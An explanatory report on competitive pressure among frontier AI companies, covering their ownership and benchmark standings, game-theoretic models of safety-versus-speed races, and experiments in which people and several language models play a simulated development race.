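# How competition, the idea of AGI and the need for capital shape what frontier AI companies do

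## The companies, the race and the claim to be tested

Frontier AI companies train models that are among the most capable in the world. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the strongest publicly available models, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are trying to catch up. Leaders of several of these companies say that competition makes them build faster or less carefully than they would choose to without rivals. This claim could be mostly an excuse, but if it is true, replacing these leaders would change little because their successors would face the same rivals and the same bills.

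OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each began partly out of unease about a company already in the field, and each gave the older companies another competitor. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it four years later. Sam Altman, Musk and others set up OpenAI in 2015, partly as a counterweight to Google. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and launched xAI in 2023; it now belongs to SpaceX, his rocket company. Anthropic was founded in 2021. Its seven founders, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, had all worked at OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* describes them as defectors worried about AI safety. Meta, the social media company, has had an AI research lab since 2013.

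### Who owns them

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division can draw on the profits of two of the world's largest advertising businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have to raise much of their money from outside, mainly for compute, the chips and data-centre time needed to train and run models. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It was the first company that does little besides frontier AI to go public. Several reports called it the first frontier AI company to do so, but Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have traded for years, and SpaceX, which includes xAI, listed in June. OpenAI is still private and may list as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

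Some of the companies also own parts of their rivals. Amazon holds nearly 15% of Anthropic's shares and Google around 13%, according to filings cited in Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. The seven founders together hold about 10%, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once Anthropic's investors, customers, distributors and competitors. When Anthropic's Claude takes a customer from Google's Gemini, Google loses a sale but gains a little as a shareholder. These stakes soften the financial rivalry, but they offer less reassurance to anyone who expects the first company past a certain level of AI to gain lasting power over the rest.

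### How close the leaders are

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, is a common yardstick for AI models. It combines nine evaluations into one score, with equal weight on knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra placed second with 62, five points above its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A day later, Google's Gemini 4 Neon took third place with 61.

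Three or four points is a small margin, and part of it depends on settings. Users can choose how much effort these models put into a problem, and Fable 5.2 scores 65 at the maximum. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the leaders tie at 62 at a lower setting. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) instead rank Astra first on a different test, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, though they rate it poor at software engineering.

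The rankings also change quickly. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported that Google's best model ranked tenth on an earlier version of the Intelligence Index. Gemini 3.5 Pro, the flagship Google had expected to release in June, had still not appeared. On 27 October, Google was still eight points behind the leader. Within weeks, Carbon had taken first place and lost it. Artificial Analysis counted Neon as Google's fourth release in seven weeks (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

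These rankings cover only models that outsiders can use, and companies hold stronger ones back, at least for a while. For example, OpenAI's published record of how well its models predict text included an internal model a further step beyond GPT-6.2, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A company therefore has to guess how far ahead or behind it is, and a nervous company will probably overestimate its rivals.

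Open-weight models trail the closed ones. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a developer that publishes them lets anyone download the model, run it and alter it. The best open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay by taking an open model's score and finding the first day a public closed model reached it. By this method, the leading open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

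Other methods give longer delays. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The measured delay depends largely on whether developers could have seen the test questions. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten on the private ones. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October so that 60% of it rested on private tests or held-out answers, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. By late November it was 18. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that the delay could reach nine months as American companies make it harder to train a model on the answers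 of a stronger one.

On these figures, a frontier company that stopped improving its models might have a few weeks before another American company passed it, and between three and ten months before anyone could download an equivalent for free. The second estimate is less certain because Chinese developers may learn a good deal from the leaders' outputs, in which case a pause by the leaders would slow those developers too.

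### What they are racing towards

Several of these companies name artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as their goal. The term means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, but the companies set different thresholds for it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a five-level scale, in which a "competent" AGI outperforms half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system could meet that standard without meeting OpenAI's. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field.

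Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building more capable AI, links the two. A company whose models speed up its research gets its next models sooner, and those may speed up the research again. Whether the gains would compound for long is an open question. But a two-month lead, which would matter little in most industries, could look decisive to a company leader who thinks such compounding is fairly likely.

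Race dynamics occur when each developer moves faster, or takes less care, than it would without rivals. The same can happen between newspapers. Suppose two local papers get the same tip about the mayor. Each editor would like another day to call a second source, and would happily wait if the other paper did. But neither knows what the other is planning, and the paper that waits may lose the story. So both publish that evening, with one source each. Neither gains an advantage over the other, and if the tip was wrong, much of the harm falls on the mayor and the readers.

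The story leaves out the possibility that the editor simply loves a scoop and would have printed the same evening with no competitor in town. An outsider could not tell that editor from one who printed because of a competitor.

### The claim, and what would test it

The companies claim that competition, beliefs about AGI and the need for capital move their decisions away from what their leaders would choose alone, even if the leaders' wishes stay the same. On this account, a company has rivals close behind it or just ahead. Its leaders believe that the first to build AGI will win something enormous, or that the wrong winner could do enormous harm, and for some of them the wrong winner is China. Staying at the frontier costs more than sales bring in, so the company needs investors, who want to see it leading. Each of these pressures gives the company more to lose by delaying. A leader who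 would like three more months to test a model has to weigh them against lost customers, staff who leave for a rival and a harder round of fundraising.

The chain can break at several points. Rivals matter less if a company's customers and staff would stay loyal through a few months in second place. A company that believes AGI is a huge prize has no one to race if no rival is close, although it may want to hurry for other reasons. For example, a leader who expects AGI to cure diseases will want it soon regardless of who else is building it. The need for money also differs greatly between a company funded by investors and one funded by search advertising.

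Leaders' statements are weak evidence here. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called on AI companies to be cautious, and Altman, who runs OpenAI, has written of the hope that the field can agree on common limits. Both may well be sincere. But leaders give up nothing by saying they want to slow down together when no joint slowdown is available, and saying so makes their companies look responsible. Their decisions are better evidence, and some kinds of decision are more informative than others.

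Timing is the easiest evidence to find. In October, two sources told Reuters that OpenAI was moving quickly to secure commitments from investors before Anthropic's listing, according to The Paypers; OpenAI declined to comment. That looks like one company reacting to another. Timing is much weaker evidence for product launches, because when Google alone releases four models in seven weeks, almost any launch will closely follow a rival's. Stronger evidence would show that a company changed an existing plan after a rival moved, for example by bringing a date forward, shortening a round of tests or dropping a project.

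Internal documents can supply that plan. An email or memo from the time shows the reasons people gave before they had to defend the decision in public. Such documents still call for some care, since managers also invoke competitors to get their staff to work harder.

A clause in a company's written safety policy can be stronger evidence. If the policy lets the company relax a safeguard once a rival has released a comparable model without it, the company has stated in advance that its competitors' actions will change its own. A sceptic can answer that people who wanted a way out of the safeguard would have written the same clause, so the clause's drafting history matters as well as its text.

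If a company turns down a contract or holds back a model, and customers or investors go to a rival as a result, the loss directly measures the pressure on the company, and the refusal proves that the pressure could be resisted. GPT-6 Cyber, an OpenAI model that found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser, might be a small example. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI offers it only to security customers it has approved. To know whether this counts, one would have to know how many sales OpenAI gave up and whether anyone else picked them up, since limiting a hacking tool to vetted buyers may simply be good business.

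Evidence against the claim comes in two main forms. One is a leader who would want speed even without competition. Signs of this would be haste when the company had a long lead, or arguments for going fast that never mention a competitor. The other is a company holding back without losing ground to rivals. Google's experience over the summer comes close to a natural experiment on the effects of being late. It missed its date for a flagship model, dropped to tenth place and was mocked, but it was back at the top within about two months, so the delay did no lasting harm to its ranking. Google is an awkward test case, however, because its other businesses can cover a bad quarter, and because the missed date doesn't show whether the company was being careful or having trouble with the model.

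OpenAI's decision to publish its prediction record is a clearer case, since the company chose to do it and acknowledged the disadvantage. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that the data "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" and that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. A company with no freedom of action would have kept the numbers to itself. But publishing them gave away information without delaying any model, and if other companies adopt the measure, OpenAI will have helped to write the rules its rivals have to follow.

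## When racing is rational: the formal models

Modellers use game theory to check whether a company that would like to be careful has reason to hurry when its rivals do. They write down what each company earns under every combination of choices, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company would gain by changing only its own. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presented an early model of this kind for AI, and most of the later papers cite it.

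"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The parameter e measures enmity, from 0, where a team values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

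Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, where s is the safety level and e is the enmity between teams. But the team also runs an extra risk of ε in the one case in n in which it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that number is above 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting safety, and more enmity makes winning more valuable. The danger falls as μ rises, because ability then matters more than cutting corners.

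The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas at μ = 2. At that value, the gap in ability between two teams can be up to twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
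| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Unexpectedly, the race in this model becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, so it takes more risks when the runner-up is close. By that rule, the three-point gap between the two leading models on the Intelligence Index in November would be a bad sign for safety.

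Having more teams can also be safer in one special case, when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. At μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

These results depend on each team choosing its safety level once. The race ends when one team wins, and no team can respond to a rival's caution or haste. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, have watched one another for years and can change course after any release.

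### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can adjust their speed continuously. They wrote the paper after Anthropic's chief executive called in September 2026 for companies to slow frontier AI development, and they ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government help.

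Each firm picks a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutions, rises at a fixed rate g, also between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard rate, which is the chance of a disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet, either stays constant or grows as the firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing does not remove the danger at once, because a model already above the threshold stays dangerous until the threshold catches up.

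Before any disaster, a firm with capability Aᵢ and a rival at Aⱼ earns profit at the rate exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), where α > β > 0. A firm's own progress raises its profit at the proportional rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the proportional rate β. When both firms advance at full speed, their profits grow at the rate α − β. The firms discount future profits at a rate r.

If both firms pace, they move at speed g along the threshold. Their profits grow at g(α − β) without risk, so the present value of all future profits, as a multiple of this year's, is 1/(r − g(α − β)). If both race, profits grow at the full α − β, but a disaster may end them. A constant hazard h has the same effect as adding h to the discount rate, so the multiple is 1/(h + r − (α − β)).

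If r = 0.3, α − β = 0.2 and g = 0.5, with all rates per year, pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1), or 5 times current annual profit. Racing is worth 6.67 times current annual profit at a hazard h of 0.05, and 4 times at a hazard of 0.15. The two are equal at h = 0.1, which is (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth that both firms give up by pacing.

Below that hazard, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not, because a firm that broke away from pacing would earn at least the racing value whatever its rival did. Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing remains an equilibrium up to a higher hazard, (1 − g)α. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and above the higher cutoff only pacing is. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the higher cutoff is 0.25, so both are equilibria at any hazard from 0.1 to 0.25 a year. For a hazard that grows with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an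 average that Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard.

### Why firms keep racing when both would rather pace

At a hazard of 0.15, both firms would prefer pacing together, which is worth 5 to each, to racing, which is worth 4. Suppose they are level and one slows down while the other keeps racing. The racing firm becomes the frontier and passes the threshold, so the hazard is 0.15, just as if both had raced. The firm that slowed has given up profit without reducing the hazard. If it keeps to speed g forever, its value is 2.

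A firm with a lead gains a little more from slowing down, since it can hold the frontier at the threshold, and so avoid the hazard h, until its rival catches up. But each year it also falls 1 − g units of capability behind where it would have been. It loses α for each unit, with nothing to offset the loss because the rival keeps advancing. Slowing alone is therefore worthwhile only if h is above (1 − g)α. When both firms slow, each regains β from the other's restraint, so slowing is worthwhile at a lower hazard.

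Company leaders often say that they would slow down if everyone did, but can't do so alone. For a firm that cares only about profit, the first claim would be false below the lower cutoff, where it earns more in a race than in a joint slowdown. Above the higher cutoff, the second claim would be false, because a leading firm at the threshold would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did. Both claims are true only between the cutoffs. Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate where real companies fall, and a company that also counted the harm of a disaster to everyone else would favour pacing at a lower hazard than a firm that cares only about profit.

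The better choice also depends on where the firms start. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.15, two evenly matched firms already past the threshold do better to race than to wait if safety work would need more than about a year to catch up. While they wait, they lose growth and the danger continues. Two firms could therefore have good reason to pace one year and, if they don't, good reason to race the next. This result is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks safety research is already far behind.

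Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall from 0.1 and 0.25 to 0.04 and 0.1, because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. But when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance past the threshold, some races remain equilibria even as g approaches the firms' top speed.

### What rivals can see

Pacing lasts because each firm expects that if it starts racing, its rival will too. In one version, both firms pace until either one races, and then both race forever. The threat of retaliation is weaker if a firm can hide its racing for a while, and frontier companies do keep their strongest models to themselves for a time.

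Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between building a model and deploying it. The rival sees nothing until deployment, so a firm that cheats by racing secretly builds a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival can respond. In the example with a hazard of 0.15, cheating is worth 10 − 6e^(−0.1L) and pacing is worth 5, so cheating is better once the lag exceeds about 1.8 years. At a hazard of 0.11, just above the lower cutoff, a lag of four months is enough to make cheating better than pacing. They suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through embedded evaluators, who are independent reviewers working inside a company with nearly the same access as its employees.

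Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information because their model treats timing differently. Their teams choose only once, so a team can use what it knows about a rival only to judge how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other's moves, and a firm that expects a response has less reason to speed up. Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to the industry today. Armstrong's might be the better guide if one company were about to take a permanent lead, because its rivals would have no time left to respond.

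*Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies firms that advance at a fixed speed and can choose only when to stop for good. Here the hazard comes from developing the technology, so it ends when both firms stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at the latest when the extra profit from one more step, against a rival that has stopped, no longer exceeds the hazard. If firms learn very slowly that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

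In the next version of the model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because a firm that would soon learn that its rival had stopped may prefer to wait for that instead of stopping first. Stopping immediately is an equilibrium again only when detection becomes even faster.

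*Racing to Ruin* also sets a lower limit on how far the race goes. In every equilibrium with perfect visibility, the frontier gets at least as far as a monopolist would take it. A single company with no competitors would therefore also accept some risk of disaster for profit, and competition accounts only for the added danger of going further. In several of the paper's worked cases, the upper and lower limits are close together.

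### When the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong picture

People commonly describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by racing whether or not the other holds back, yet both would be better off if they both held back than if they both raced.

To see when the description fits, suppose that the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model had to choose between speed g and speed 1 at the start and keep that speed forever. Fudenberg and Koh do not set the problem up this way, but their profit function gives the values, using the same numbers as before.

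| Hazard per year | Race while the rival paces | Both pace | Both race | Pace while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 33 | 5 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.15 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The middle row is a prisoner's dilemma. At a hazard of 0.08, racing is again the better choice whatever the rival does, but each firm is also better off if both race than if both slow down. Game theorists call this Deadlock. The single-round payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) have this form, although the risk that players accumulate over many rounds can turn the whole race into a dilemma.

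At 0.30 each firm does best by copying the other. This is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. In a stag hunt, a firm that is sure its rival will slow down wants to slow down too, so the hard part of an agreement is making each firm sure. In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm that is sure its rival will slow down still does better by racing, so an agreement also needs penalties.

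The results change again when firms can change speed. At 0.15, a firm that breaks away now gets about 4 instead of 10, because its rival soon races as well. The threat of a future race deters firms from breaking away, so two firms in what looks like a prisoner's dilemma can pace indefinitely. At 0.30, the firms do not even need assurance to avoid an endless race, since whichever is ahead at the threshold would slow down for a while anyway.

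*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler game between two sides that could each build superintelligence. Winning is worth W and losing is worth −W, but if the winner loses control, which happens with probability q, both sides get −D. If neither side builds, both get zero. Building while the other side holds back is worth (1 − q)W − qD. When q exceeds W/(W + D), this is negative and the game is a stag hunt. That threshold is 10% for someone who thinks losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% for someone who thinks the two are equally large.

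The decision to race therefore depends heavily on how much the decision-maker values winning. A commenter on the essay pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could determine whether a given person dies of old age or lives more or less forever. A leader who believed this might set W very high, and would then race at levels of risk that most other people would refuse.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the other side. It argues that if the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would hit everyone, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether a firm delays. The firm that slowed alone in the earlier example was in much the same position, since it lost profit and still faced its rival's disaster. The conclusion depends on later firms getting little. It would no longer hold if a rule made the winner share enough of the prize, and well-designed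 legal liability could have the same effect.

The sides may also be unequal. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each either pause or race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They find four kinds of outcome, and the prisoner's dilemma is only part of one of them. The incentive to race is strongest when the two states are nearly level. When the gap is wide, the leader may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the laggard races for a small chance to overtake. Reducing the winner's advantage makes a joint pause easier to sustain. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly treats a race between states as a problem of trust, because the same power that makes a technology worth racing for also makes the race most dangerous.

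### More firms, and how much faster they go

Two-player games fix the number of competitors, which is one of the few things governments can influence directly. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, when more firms split the same total resources, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI, if it arrives, is more likely to lead to doom.

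Beyond a critical number of firms, each one races even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. By this reasoning, a chief executive can warn of disaster and still spend billions on the technology without being inconsistent.

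Whether it helps to give each firm more resources depends on the same critical number of firms. More resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, they can spend some of the added resources on safety and lower the risk, but in a crowded market the added resources go into the race. A cap on compute could therefore raise the risk in an industry with few companies.

The result on fragmentation assumes that new firms divide an existing pool of resources. It therefore fits the breakup of one large company better than the founding of Anthropic or xAI, which brought new investors and new data centres into the industry.

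Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much each reason for going too fast matters. In the model, three labs each decide what share of their compute to spend on capability research during a takeoff, the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human scientists in every field. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Gan's starting point is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, with half of compute going to research, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

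He then asks how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a lab accepts it. Under a common rule that binds all three labs, the answer is 0.25% a month, the rate at which they discount the future. A lab deciding alone requires about 8.3% a month, 33 times as much. Of the difference, 0.50% arises because the lab ignores the harm its speed does to the other two, and 7.5% because waiting would improve their odds of winning the prize. Under the common rule, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

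How much of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule Gan attributes to the contest for the prize depends on the order of the calculation. If he removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If he first makes each lab count all the harm that its speed does, the chance falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39%. Because the two causes multiply each other, neither has a fixed share, and the contest's average over the two orders is 65%. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the contest's share is 69% if it is removed first, 20% if it is removed second, and 44% on average.

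In Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more labs. With two labs, each spends 11% of its compute on research and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four, each spends 95%, the model's maximum, and the chance is 81%. Gan gives each added lab its own compute, unlike Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, so the two papers find a similar danger in different situations.

The models differ more on what a single cautious company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one firm believably commits to going slowly, its rivals slow down as well. In Gan's model, if one lab adopts the very low research share set by the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as if the rule bound all three labs. How much rivals slow depends on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving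 lab keeps.

Gan also finds that open publication would slow the labs to the same pace as the common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear its full share of the danger its research added. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals, which the model ignores, would also read what they published.

The size of the contest is the paper's least well-supported estimate, because Gan did not observe it. He assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on research, worked out how strong their motives would have to be, and attributed to the contest whatever discounting and the shared hazard could not explain. He says that the assumed half largely determines the contest's share. For some inputs, no contest, however strong, produces the assumed speed. This happens, for example, when the takeoff is shorter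 than about 13 months or when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10% for the chance of catastrophe, but Gan argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

The method also cannot distinguish a lab that fears losing from one that wants AI soon. Gan sets the discount rate at 3% a year. By his equations, three labs that discounted the future at about 33% a year would also spend half of their compute on research, even with no prize to compete for. A common rule would then lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 33%, rather than to 6%, because much of the haste would come from the labs' own impatience.

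## How people and AI models behave in race experiments

The formal models show what firms would do if they calculated their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people actually behave in a simplified race. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 340 finished, and most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 338 players. Their average age was in the late twenties, half were women and 44% were South African.

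Each player represented a company racing one randomly chosen rival for "technological supremacy". In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, without talking. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points. Two Safe choices earned each player 1 point, and two Unsafe choices earned each 2. When the choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The player who had moved further by the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split it. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

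Choosing Unsafe carried a risk that took effect only at the end of the race, when the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who tied faced the same risk, but losers faced none, regardless of how often they had chosen Unsafe.

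### A sample race

The table shows an invented race between companies A and B under these rules, with a maximum risk of 60%. A's figure comes first in each pair.

| Round | A chooses | B chooses | Points earned | Total steps | Setback risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0% and 0% |
| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 and 0.6 | 2.5 and 2 | 30% and 0% |
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 and 2.4 | 3.5 and 3.5 | 20% and 20% |
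| 4 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 and 2 | 5 and 5 | 30% and 30% |
| 5 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 and 2.4 | 6 and 6.5 | 24% and 36% |
| 6 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 and 2 | 7.5 and 8 | 30% and 40% |

Both companies choose Safe in round 1. A chooses Unsafe in round 2 and takes a half-step lead. In round 3, B chooses Unsafe and draws level, while A returns to Safe. A's risk falls in that round because it depends on the share of Unsafe choices, not their number. Both choose Unsafe in round 4. In round 5, only B chooses Unsafe, which puts it ahead, and the race continues after the computer's draw. A chooses Unsafe in round 6 to try to catch up, but B does too, and the race ends.

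B wins by half a step and holds 110.4 points, but has a 40% chance of losing them all, so its expected earnings are about 66 points. A keeps its 8.6 points, worth 17 pence. If B had chosen Safe in round 6, the two would have tied, and B's expected earnings would have been 41 points.

The prize is so much larger than the payments for each round that even a tiny lead is very valuable. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds wins the full prize. The setback risk is then under 7% in the 60% group and 10% in the 90% group. But if both players always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 27 points in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group, compared with 59 if both always choose Safe.

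### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but from the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. At a maximum risk of 10%, they chose it 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Players who calculated perfectly would have chosen Unsafe almost always at 10% and 60% and almost never at 90%.

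Even the difference between the 10% group and the others is doubtful. The researchers added that group after seeing the first results and ran each level of risk on different dates, so players were not randomly assigned to the groups. About 69% of players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant.

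Players' attitudes to risk did not predict their behaviour either. Before the race, each player picked one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous choice. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs, because two players who both prefer Unsafe will seem to copy each other. Among players who had last chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.9 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe. In a regression that gives each pair its own baseline, that figure falls to 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance.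 This regression may overcorrect, because a pair's baseline also absorbs some of the players' real influence on each other.

The evidence that being ahead or behind affects players' choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result is barely statistically significant, and stops being significant if the regression leaves out the player's first choice of the race. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated odds of choosing it again were instead about 20% higher for each step ahead. Across all situations, position had no clear effect. However, people who keep choosing Unsafe tend to be ahead because of it, which could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind.

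*Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) provides firmer evidence that people take more risk when they fall behind. In its experiments, 657 finance professionals and 432 students made investment decisions. Professionals who were behind took more risk when their pay depended on their rank, and also when they saw a ranking that did not affect their pay. Students who were behind took more risk only when their pay depended on their rank. If AI researchers respond like the professionals, a public leaderboard could lead a trailing company to take more risk even if its customers ignored the leaderboard.

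### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game. The main comparison uses seven models: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The title describes them as frontier models, but the OpenAI and Google models are small, cheap versions. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself.

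Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. It was 56% for people and between 73% and 83% for the Gemini models. The table gives the rates over the whole race at each level of maximum risk, leaving out the first round for people.

| Player | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
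| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

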